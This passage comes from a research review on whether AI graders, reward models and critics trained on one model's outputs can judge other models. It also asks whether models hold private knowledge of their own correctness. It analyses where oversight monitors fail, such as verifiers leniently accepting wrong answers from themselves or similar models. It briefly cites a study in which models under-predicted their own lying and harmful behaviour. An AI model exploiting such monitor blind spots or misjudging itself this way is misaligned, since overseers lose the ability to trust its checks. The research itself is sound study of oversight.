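If private knowledge contributes so little, the skill must come from the other three sources. Xiao and colleagues estimated their contributions by removing information step by step. They compared two graders built from Qwen3-8B, both judging answers from Llama 3.1 8B. One learned only from that model's record, while the other, a general grader, learned from the records of eight models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two Llama models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B itself.

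| What the grader sees | Accuracy, one record | AUROC, one record | Accuracy, eight records | AUROC, eight records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full answer | 79.2% | 0.857 | 82.0% | 0.890 |
| Question and answer letter | 74.5% | 0.810 | 78.9% | 0.852 |
| Question only | 70.4% | 0.735 | 72.0% | 0.781 |

A grader that sees only the question can use only what it has learned about which questions the generator tends to get wrong, but its AUROC is already well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding the chosen letter raises AUROC the most, because the grader can compare the answer with what it knows about the subject. The full text adds a further 0.047 for the grader with one record and 0.038 for the general one. Xiao and colleagues attribute this last gain to phrasing, but phrasing is probably not the only source, because the full text also contains the model's working, where a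 grader may find a mistake.

The general grader is ahead in every row, so something it learned from other models also applies to Llama. Accuracy and AUROC support different explanations of what it learned. Its lead in accuracy grows from 1.6 to 4.4 points once it sees the letter, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that using one's knowledge to check an answer transfers especially well. Its lead in AUROC is largest with the question alone, at 0.046, and shrinks to 0.033 with the full answer. By that measure, it mostly learned from the other records which questions are hard for models in general. The eight models' accuracies have a standard deviation of less than five points in ten MMLU subjects, so there is a shared pattern to learn.

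A further experiment, in which the researchers removed the generator's name from the letter-only version, helps explain the disagreement. The general grader's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.852 to 0.847. The grader apparently uses the name to estimate how often that model is right, which shifts its cut-off, and much less to identify which answers are wrong. It cannot make that estimate from the name of an unfamiliar generator.

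### One record or eight

In the comparison closest to this report's question, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. After training on its own record, it judged 81.4% of them correctly, with an AUROC of 0.835. Adding the records of seven other models raised these figures to 83.4% and 0.867 and cut its calibration error from 3.5% to 2.1%. This general grader, trained on all eight records, also beat single-record graders on the other seven models' answers. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, a version trained on six models' records beat single-record graders for both generators that Xiao and colleagues report.

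The general grader learned from a wider variety of generators, but it also had eight times as many examples, so either difference could explain its better results. Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of grader on Llama 3.1 8B until they stopped improving, and the general one still led by 84.5% to 82.2%. This rules out too little training time as the explanation, but the larger number of distinct answers could still explain the lead. A cleaner test would compare training Qwen3-8B on eight of its own answers to each question with training it on one answer from each of eight models. Until someone runs that test, the safe conclusion is that other models' answers are useful training data even for a grader that will only judge its own answers.

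### New generators and new questions

Xiao and colleagues also tested the general grader on two models absent from its training. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, it judged 80.0% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.876, while a grader trained on Phi-3-mini's own record scored 78.7% and 0.853. On Qwen3-32B, the results were nearly the same, with 87.1% and 0.877 for the general grader and 87.3% and 0.876 for the one trained on the model's own record. Phi-3-mini is the stronger evidence, because no model from its family was among the eight, while Qwen3-32B is a larger model from the grader's own family.

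So a grader can do just as well when the generator changes, at least on new questions from the same exam. But this grader was trained on answers from eight generators, including strong and weak models from three developers. The results show that good grading doesn't require private knowledge, and that a broadly trained grader can grade a new model well. Xiao and colleagues did not train a grader on one model's record and test it on another's, so their results don't establish whether a grader that has seen only its own answers would do as well. Such a grader could have learned phrasing habits and weak subjects specific to one model, with nothing in its training to correct this.

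Changing the questions hurt the general grader more than changing the generator did. This grader, trained on MMLU, judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions. It ranked the answers as well as a grader trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 versus 0.895), but it assigned them the wrong probabilities. Its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 both for the TriviaQA grader and for its own judgements of Llama on MMLU. Recalibrating it with labels for 5% of TriviaQA reduced the error to 0.031 and raised its accuracy from 82.8% to 84.4%, level with the TriviaQA grader's.

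Simpler graders can also lose their ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was correct. Probes trained on one dataset did poorly on others, and training on several datasets raised their AUROC by 23 to 42 points out of 100 for three modern chat models. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that small predictors of a model's confidence carried over to new datasets within a domain, such as factual recall, but did much worse when moved from factual recall to maths. Another company's model often comes with new kinds of work, so a grader trained on its own maths solutions may have to generalise to both a new model and new tasks.

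### What agreement between models hides

A weakness of the swap test is that models tend to get the same questions right, so an outside model can predict which questions another model will get right using only information about itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this overlap can hide private knowledge where it exists.

The graders in this study were probes rather than whole models. The researchers gave each question to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and recorded each model's activations as it finished reading, before it began to answer. They then trained probes to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly. An own probe read the target's activations, while an outside probe read another model's activations on the same question. Both were trained on the same labels, which marked whether the target answered each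 question correctly.

Across all questions, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over outside probes, which use another model's activations, much as Xiao and colleagues had found. Gemma's own probe did beat the outside probes on factual questions, but this seems to reflect general strength rather than self-knowledge, because probes on Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside predictors of the other two models.

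Gemma and Llama were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and about 75% of the maths questions. So even if Gemma's activations perfectly predicted Gemma's success and contained nothing specific to Llama, they would still correctly predict whether Llama succeeded on about 80% of the factual questions. Llama's activations might contain information about Llama's success that Gemma's lack, but a test over all questions could easily miss it, because Gemma's activations would predict Llama's success nearly as well.

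Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes, trained on all the questions, but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the probes had been trained only on those questions, an outside probe could have scored well by learning to treat the other model's success as a sign of the target's failure.

On these disputed questions, each of the three models' own probe beat the outside probes on all three factual datasets. It had no advantage on the two maths datasets, and on one of them the outside probes did better at most layers. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones. Ashuach and colleagues think the probe picks up whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory, which differs between models. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself, so it can be detected from any capable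 model.

The advantage is usually given as about 5%, but this is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside source, the three original models' advantages in AUROC were between 0.015 and 0.034. The largest was Gemma's on TriviaQA, which closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. These figures imply that the best outside probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The signal is real but weak, at least when averaged over layers. At the best single layer, Gemma's advantage rose to 0.081.

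The method also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. During training, the probe learns that signs of success in the other model predict success in the target, because they usually do. On the disputed questions, those signs are always misleading. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from the outside probe being misled rather than from the own probe having more information. This could happen only if the other model's activations contain information specific to that model, so the effect supports the existence of private signals but makes their size hard to judge.

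This weakens the broad claim that models have no private knowledge of their correctness, because Xiao and colleagues tested on all questions, where agreement between Qwen and Llama could have hidden a small self-advantage. It weakens their practical result much less. If private knowledge improved accuracy by five points on the 20% of questions where models disagree, it would add one point overall, and Qwen's greater knowledge added more than that when it judged Llama. The probes also had only the question as input, and a grader that can read the answer has better evidence than a faint signal that the answer might go wrong.

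A grader trained on its own outputs may be worse at grading other models, and this risk depends on the subject. On factual questions, part of its skill could come from reading its own memory, and it would lose that part when grading another model. Ashuach and colleagues found no such part in maths. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and did not cover coding or common-sense reasoning.

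### The wider debate on self-knowledge

Whether a model can tell that it is right is part of the broader question of whether it knows anything about itself that an equally well-informed outsider doesn't. The standard test comes from *Looking Inward* (2024). Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own replies, such as whether it would answer a prompt with an even number or what the second character of its reply would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one and compared the two.

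Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama's accuracy on its own behaviour was 48.5%, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy on its own behaviour was 49.4%, compared with 36.6% for Llama. Because both models had this advantage, it can't be explained by one being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

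These were short replies that a model might be able to simulate internally before answering. The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would give in to a hint or to a user's doubts. Llama scored 74.5% at predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% at predicting Llama. Models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Judging a long solution is more like these tasks than like predicting the second character of a short reply.

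Later versions of the test have mostly found that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict how often a change to the prompt would alter their answers. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did show an own-model advantage when paired with each other. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether models could predict if a specific edit to a prompt would change a behaviour already shown. After training, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, models are also no better at guessing their own sampling temperature, which controls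 how random their outputs are, than another model's.

A model's apparent self-knowledge may often be knowledge of AI models in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models how often they would do things such as lie or abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the replies with measured behaviour. Even when models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

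Some evidence suggests that a model may start with an advantage in explaining itself, which another model needs more training data to match. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features found in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its own final performance, depending on the task and measure, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its own.

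*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations contain information specific to that model. For example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. Using an explanation from a different family's model that had reached the same decision lowered that share by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Between 5% and 15% of self-explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the similar case wrong.

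A model could have this advantage without introspection. If it believes that age matters most for heart disease, that belief can shape both its decision and its explanation. A substitute model that reached the same decision for other reasons will give those reasons instead. The substitutes also had no record of the first model's past decisions. In the tests by Zeng and by Karvonen and their colleagues, the outside model did have such a record, and the advantage was inconsistent or absent. This matters when choosing a grader because a developer can often collect past outputs from the model being graded.

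*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a study of judgements about language in which a model's apparent advantage in answering questions about itself came largely from similarity between models. Closely related models may share much of what seems private to each, so a grader could keep this part of its skill when grading models in its own family and lose it when grading others.

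Self-knowledge can also go out of date. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described an earlier version of themselves. DeepSeek and Moonshot train their models to judge and to answer during the same period, so a model that learns it is weak at geometry may have improved a few thousand steps later. Its knowledge of how to compute an area would still be just as useful for judging anyone's solution.

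## How trained graders do on other models' outputs

Xiao and colleagues' general grader did well on outputs from two models absent from its training, but it had been trained on outputs from eight others. A developer who wants one model to oversee another may only have a grader trained on outputs from a single source. Such a grader's apparent loss of skill depends heavily on what it is compared with.

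RLHFlow, an open-source project on reward models, built several graders on Llama 3.1 8B to score maths solutions. It trained some on solutions from a version of Mistral 7B and others on solutions from DeepSeek's 7B maths model. In each test, the generator writes 1,024 solutions to a problem and the grader picks the one it scores highest. The obvious alternative is a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer and needs no grader.

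On the competition problems of MATH, the step-by-step grader trained on Mistral's solutions reached 46.3% with Mistral as the generator, 9.5 points above the vote. With DeepSeek as the generator, it reached 56.9%, half a point below the vote. Training on Mistral's solutions instead of DeepSeek's explains only 1.2 points of this 10-point drop relative to the vote, since a grader trained on DeepSeek's own solutions beat the vote by 0.7 points. The other 8.8 points came from the switch to DeepSeek, which gains more from voting (19 points) than Mistral does (8 points).

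A fair test of transfer therefore holds the outputs fixed and changes only the grader's training data.

### Same outputs, different training

RLHFlow's results allow this comparison for process reward models, which score every step of a solution, and outcome reward models, which score the solution as a whole.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, made a similar comparison for coding agents, which read a code base, run commands and edit files over many turns. Their graders, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the whole run and predict a single word, YES if the agent fixed the problem and NO if it didn't. The score is

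score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The training labels came from running each project's tests. Some graders learned from runs by the agent they would later judge, either Qwen3-Coder-Flash or the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Others learned from runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each grader then chose among 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues in open-source software.

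| Generator, test and grader | One attempt | Grader trained on this generator | Grader trained on another | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, school maths, process | 83.9% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 7B, school maths, outcome | 83.9% | 93.4% | 90.3% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH, process | 38.4% | 58.1% | 56.9% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH, outcome | 38.4% | 52.4% | 54.9% | 118% |
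| Qwen3-Coder-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 51.6% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max, SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 90% |

In most rows, the grader trained on another model's outputs keeps about 90% of the gain. The differences are small enough to be partly noise, since 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified is two tasks. The 118% is less impressive than it looks, because both outcome graders scored below majority vote (57.4%) on MATH.

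AUROC barely changed either. On Flash's runs it was 0.785 when the grader was trained on Flash's own data and 0.778 when it was trained on Claude's. On Max's runs it was 0.727 with Max's own data and 0.728 with Claude's. Calibration was less stable. Training on Claude's runs raised the calibration error on Max's runs from 6.7% to 14.5%, but lowered it on Flash's from 14.8% to 11.3%. This matters to a developer who accepts every run above a fixed score, but not to one who only wants the best of several attempts.

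Mixing the two sources gave the best AUROC for both agents, 0.804 and 0.751. It helped less with choosing the best attempt, where it scored one point higher for Flash and 0.8 points lower for Max than using the agent's own runs alone.

None of these graders trained on self-generated data in the strict sense. RLHFlow's graders are Llama models trained on outputs from Mistral or DeepSeek, and Shum and colleagues' grader is related to the agents it judged. The table shows that a grader often doesn't need training examples from the model it will judge, but not what happens when all the examples are the grader's own.

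An earlier experiment with coding agents found a much larger loss. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) trained both the agent and the grader from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. When a grader trained only on runs by Claude and GPT-4o chose among several of the agent's attempts, the figure levelled off at around 22%. A grader trained on both those runs and the agent's own raised it to 27% with eight attempts. Training the grader on the agent's runs alone gave a moderate improvement.

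The amount of data may explain part of the contrast. The SWE-Gym researchers had 443 successful runs from Claude and GPT-4o and 875 from their own agent, and paired each set with an equal number of failed runs. Shum and colleagues found that graders trained on fewer than 5,000 runs could get worse as they chose among more attempts, because a single bad run with a mistakenly high score is enough to fail the task. The kinds of failure may also have differed. The SWE-Gym agent got stuck repeating the same action in 24% of its runs, and the training data for a grader trained only on Claude and GPT-4o runs may have included few such failures.

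### The strength of the generator

Graders seem to do worse on new models, even though a change of training data often does little harm. One reason is that the new model is often stronger, which makes its errors harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues also measured how this affects a grader's usefulness. They prompted GPT-4o to read maths solutions and discarded those it judged wrong. On 181 fairly easy problems, Google's Gemma 2 27B led the smaller Gemma 2 9B by 10.3 points before this filtering and by 2.5 points afterwards, because the filter helped the weaker model more.

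Using a better grader did not solve the problem. GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for filtering strong generators' solutions, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues also found the decline in error detection when they tested reasoning models and the much larger Qwen3-235B.

Problem difficulty has a separate effect, mainly on *a*, the share of right answers that the grader accepts. Zhou and colleagues found that graders tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are grading. On hard problems, the grader's own solution is often wrong. In 39% of the cases where a grader rejected a right answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in solving the problem. So a grader that switches to grading a stronger model on harder problems may accept more wrong answers and reject more right ones, even if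 it never learned anything specific to the old model.

The pattern is less consistent for trained graders. Shum and colleagues tested three graders of coding agents, including their finished one. All three graders ranked runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max less accurately than runs by the weaker Qwen3-Coder-Flash, but each was least accurate on OpenHands-LM-32B, the weakest of the three agents.

These AUROC figures also pool runs from all 500 tasks, so a grader can raise its score by recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same task. The SWE-Gym grader had an AUROC of 0.776 on Flash's runs, almost the same as the 0.783 of Shum and colleagues' finished grader. Yet the attempts it chose solved 51.2% of tasks, no better than a single attempt, while the finished grader's choices solved 62.0%. The SWE-Gym grader's weaker result may be due as much to the length of the runs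 as to the change of agent. Earlier graders of this type mostly read up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and only 12.5% of the runs in one of Shum and colleagues' tests fitted within that limit.

### Graders that steer each step

A process reward model can guide a solution while the generator writes it, as well as choose among finished ones. In beam search, the generator writes several versions of the next step, the grader keeps the ones it scores highest, and the generator continues from those, so a mistaken score affects everything that follows.

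Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested seven process reward models with Llama and Qwen generators. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to MATH-500 problems, search guided by Skywork and Qwen graders improved markedly with more computation. Search guided by RLHFlow's graders or the older Math-Shepherd still performed poorly, sometimes worse than a majority vote. Those graders were usually more effective at choosing among finished solutions than at guiding search. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are hard to generalise across generators, and that judging each step of an unfamiliar model's work can trap the search in a bad line of reasoning.

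The mismatch in training data cannot be the whole explanation. The Qwen graders were trained on Qwen models' solutions, so Llama's were unfamiliar to them too, yet they worked well. RLHFlow's graders worked badly even though they were built on Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that wrote the solutions. Better training labels are a plausible reason for the difference. Qwen's developers used a language model to remove faulty steps that the automatic labelling had marked as good. With the best grader and search method, Llama solved 80.6% of MATH-500, compared with 66.4% by majority vote and 49.8% in one attempt.

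A grader seems to learn some of the style of the model that wrote its training data. RLHFlow's two process reward models share a base model and a training recipe, but one was trained on DeepSeek solutions averaging 333 tokens and the other on Mistral solutions averaging 237. When each grader guided the same generator under the same budget, the generator wrote nearly twice as much with the DeepSeek-trained grader. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the Mistral-trained grader gave high scores to short responses and steered Llama to wrong answers, while the DeepSeek-trained one steered it to right answers. The difference in the length of the training solutions is a likely cause, but the two data sets also differ in other ways.

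Voting can limit the damage from such habits. With Skywork's 7B grader, taking the single highest-scoring answer gave 83.0% to 85.8%, depending on the method used to combine step scores, compared with 86.8% for a plain majority vote. Adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer gave 86.6% to 87.0%. With Qwen's 7B grader, every method was within 0.2 points of the plain majority vote.

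### A critic trained on its own solutions

The most direct evidence on self-generated data comes from code. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to criticise programs that the same model had written. Their method, CTRL, has two stages:

1. The model writes a solution, and a program runs it against tests. The model then sees the results and writes a critique. Fine-tuning teaches it to write such critiques without the results.
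2. The model writes several critiques of a solution, and an unchanged copy of the original model revises the solution after reading each one. A critique earns a reward if the revised solution passes the tests.

At test time, the critic and the generator take turns until the critic judges the solution correct or five rounds have passed. Xie and colleagues paired the critic with its own base model and with GPT-4o, a stronger generator from an unrelated family. The important comparison is with the untrained version of the critic, because a second attempt may help regardless of the critique's quality.

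| Solutions that pass the tests | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, own model | 7.9% | 9.2% | 16.2% |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o | 20.6% | 19.5% | 25.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, own model | 30.5% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 32.3% | 35.5% | 34.1% |
| MBPP+, own model | 77.8% | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o | 77.7% | 76.1% | 77.9% |

On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, training the critic added 7 points when its own model wrote the solutions and 6 when GPT-4o did. On MBPP+, a set of basic exercises, the gains were 2.7 and 1.9 points. On LiveCodeBench, which uses recent problems, training added 3.8 points with the critic's own model but reduced GPT-4o's score by 1.4. GPT-4o repaired 5.4% of all its LiveCodeBench solutions with the untrained critic and only 3.2% with the trained one. It also broke fewer correct solutions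 with the trained critic, 1.4% against 2.1%, so training may have made the critic too reluctant to call for changes to GPT-4o's solutions.

On CodeContests, the untrained critic's advice led each generator to turn about 31% of its correct solutions into wrong ones. After training, this fell to 11% for the critic's own model and 15% for GPT-4o. The share of wrong solutions that ended up right rose from 4% to 10% for the critic's own model and from 7% to 10% for GPT-4o. Most of the improvement in preserving correct solutions therefore carried over to GPT-4o, but less of the improvement in fixing wrong ones did.

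These figures also depend on how well each generator uses advice, so they measure judging only indirectly. A direct measure for the critic's own model is F1, which for wrong solutions is

F1 = 2 × wrong solutions flagged / (all solutions flagged + all wrong solutions)

Training raised this from 34% to 45% on CodeContests. Xie and colleagues give no matching figure for GPT-4o's programs, but they tested the critic on 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses in JudgeBench, which covers general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. It picked the better response 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

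*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* shows why trained critics should be compared with untrained ones. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, without training it, to criticise answers by the larger Phi-4. Phi-4's accuracy on a test of following instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. Some of that gain may not come from the critiques, because the experiment has no condition in which Phi-4 reconsiders its answer without one. The content of the critiques mattered to some extent. On graduate-level science questions, Phi-4 produced at least one right answer in 16 attempts 90.4% of the time with ordinary critiques and 83.8% of the time with none. The figure was 83.3% with critiques chosen, where possible, because they had already turned a right answer wrong.

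### Checks written as programs

A grader can be fixed code that a language model wrote beforehand. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had language models write small sets of Python functions that accept or reject an output. A model drafts several sets after seeing GPT-4.1's outputs with their correct labels. It then looks at examples that a set wrongly accepted or rejected, diagnoses the fault and rewrites the functions. After 20 rounds, the method keeps the best set, which has between one and six functions. When the functions are used to judge an output, a language model may first extract items for them to examine, such as the final answer.

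Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then applied these functions, unchanged, to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to the same questions. Five models had each written a set of functions for every benchmark, and the table gives the average F1 of the five sets.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1, first draft | GPT-4.1, after search | Gemini, first draft | Gemini, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 43.9 | 68.2 | 52.1 | 74.1 |
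| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 41.1 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 58.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 32.8 | 54.9 | 29.5 | 52.5 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | 37.8 | 76.6 | 44.5 | 55.0 |

On three of the benchmarks, what the search learned from GPT-4.1's outputs was almost as useful for grading Gemini's. The largest gain on Gemini's outputs, 54.4 points, came on IFBench. This figure compares the final functions with the first draft, so it measures the benefit of the search, not how well grading performance carried over from GPT-4.1 to Gemini. The GPT-4.1 scores are also somewhat inflated because they come from the outputs that guided the search.

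ComplexFuncBench is the exception. The search gained 39 points on GPT-4.1's outputs and only 11 on Gemini's, and almost all of those 11 came from one set. Two sets gained nothing and one lost 3.6 points. But this may be a poor test of transfer. Six of the ten Gemini scores behind the averages are exactly 49.7, which suggests functions that give every output the same verdict. If F1 is an average over right and wrong outputs, a set that rejects everything scores

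F1 = q / (1 + q)

where q is the share of outputs that are wrong. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 38.3% of these tasks, which gives 27.7, a score that appears repeatedly among its first drafts. A score of 49.7 implies that q is about 99%. Gemini was therefore probably wrong on nearly every task, and the scores depend on a handful of right outputs.

The functions that the search kept help explain the good results on other models' outputs. Fewer of them than before the search checked only that an answer mentioned certain items. More checked whether its parts agreed with each other or made logical sense, and a contradiction is a fault whichever model wrote it. However, format checks, which depend more on how a model lays out its answers, were already the most common type and became more common.

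### Preferences and unfamiliar forms

People disagree about what makes a good open-ended answer, which is a further problem for reward models that grade such answers. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) separates two changes that usually occur together: prompt shift, where the requests are new, and response shift, where the requests stay the same but the responses come from a different source. A developer who changes only the generator causes a response shift.

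They compared an ordinary reward model with one that is implicit in the generator itself. After direct preference optimisation, the training method behind *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, one can read a score off the trained model:

score(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the trained model's probability for the answer, π₀ is the starting model's probability for it, and β is a constant. The two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the implicit one was less accurate by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. It was also less accurate in a controlled response shift, in which new answers came from two versions of Llama 3 8B. The model that both wrote and graded answers therefore generalised less well as a grader, although its scores are calculated from probabilities, without any reasoning about the answer.

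Results varied widely when the requests and the labellers, human or model, also changed. An ordinary reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a collection labelled by GPT-4, chose the human favourite in 74.4% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. One trained on Arena's own data did so in 74.1%. On Anthropic's collection of human preferences about its early assistants, the UltraFeedback model scored 58.0%, while one trained on that collection scored 70.4%. These reward models had only 2 billion parameters and date from 2024, but a larger grader would still have to learn which standard applies.

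Even when the right answer is undisputed, a grader can misjudge a response because of how the answer is expressed. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave graders a reference answer and asked whether a response by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, matched it. The 3,989 questions came from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The best grader trained for this task was right 89.1% of the time overall and 96.5% in chemistry. But the trained graders tended to reject right answers in unusual forms. General models prompted to grade accepted more of these answers but were also more likely to accept wrong ones.

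### How far the evidence reaches

Trained graders transfer best to other models' outputs when a test or an answer key defines success in the same way for every generator. In those cases, process reward models for maths and graders of coding agents do nearly as well when trained on another model's outputs, if they have enough examples with sound labels. Critics are less predictable. Training a critic with CTRL helped GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks but hurt it on a third. Reward models for preferences can lose most of their advantage over guessing when the standard for a good output changes along with the generator.

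No study seems to have trained a grader only on its own outputs and then tested it on several unrelated model families. CTRL comes closest, but it tests only one unrelated generator on one subject. It also didn't train a second critic in the same way on GPT-4o's programs, the kind of comparison that made RLHFlow's results informative. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the smaller gain with GPT-4o comes from the critic's narrow training and how much from GPT-4o's mistakes being harder to find.

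## Why graders miss errors in their own and similar models' outputs

Training made Xie and colleagues' critic slightly more useful to its own model than to GPT-4o. Graders without such practice often show the reverse pattern. They accept more wrong answers from themselves, and from models like them, than from unrelated models. Suppose the maths grader accepts a solution that relies on a false rule, that a rectangle with a longer perimeter always has a larger area. Any of these mechanisms could be responsible:

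- Shared error: the grader believes the rule too. It would accept the solution whoever wrote it and however they worded it.
- Familiar text: the solution reads much as the grader would have written it, and the grader mistakes familiarity for quality. It would reject the same argument in less familiar words.
- Own past act: the solution stands in the conversation as something the grader has just done. It would reject the identical text if a user pasted it into a new conversation.

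A grader that misses an error because it makes the same error itself will also miss it in other models' outputs, while leniency towards its own past actions should mostly disappear when it grades another model's.

### Shared errors

The broadest comparison comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, in which Lu, Teehan and colleagues prompted 37 open models to verify each other's answers on nine benchmarks, without training them as graders. The benchmarks range from Sudoku and competition maths to general knowledge. Their main measure is

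verifier gain = precision − generator's accuracy

This is the improvement a user gets by sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. It can differ a lot between verifiers that are equally accurate. Take a generator that is right 60% of the time:

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 20% |
| Correct verdicts | 77% | 77% |
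| Precision | 74% | 85% |
| Verifier gain | 14 points | 25 points |

The user needs an average of 1.9 answers before the strict verifier accepts one, compared with 1.3 for the lenient verifier. When Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

Verification helped most when the verifier and generator came from different families, less when they were different models from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. For the strongest models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, self-checking helped very little. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. The prompt described every answer as a student's, so leniency towards its own past actions is unlikely to explain why a model accepted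 its own wrong answers.

Similarity mattered even between model families. Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of 12 models into vectors representing their content and measured how close each pair of models was. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models closer to them, and between families the gain from verification also fell as closeness increased. But solutions can be close because they contain the same mistake or because they read alike. False acceptance also rose with the probability the verifier gives to the generator's text, which is a measure of familiarity. These results show that similarity is a problem, but not which mechanism causes it.

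The ordering of the families also has a weakness, because part of the advantage of checking other families may come from checking weaker models. A strong verifier's average for other families includes answers from weak models, whose errors are easier to spot. Weak models also leave more room for improvement, since the gain can be at most 50 points for a generator that is right half the time and 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. But the study probably understates the benefit of an unrelated verifier, because some of its pairs between families are close relatives. Its "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models retrained by DeepSeek, and it counts a base model and its finished version as separate families.

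Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training, which improves problem-solving. After it, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking, but they became much more useful for checking answers from other model families.

One possible explanation is that training makes a model favor its own way of reasoning more strongly. A rival explanation is that strong models already check their work while solving problems. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

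Checking answers while solving can raise a model's false acceptance rate even if its judgement stays the same. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 100 problems and would notice 20 of them on a second look. If it checks only afterwards, it accepts the other 20, so its false acceptance rate is 50%. If it checks while solving and fixes the 20 it notices, it accepts all 20 errors that remain, and the rate is 100%. Its answers are better, but another check by the same model would catch none of the remaining errors. A verifier that misses different errors could still catch some of them.

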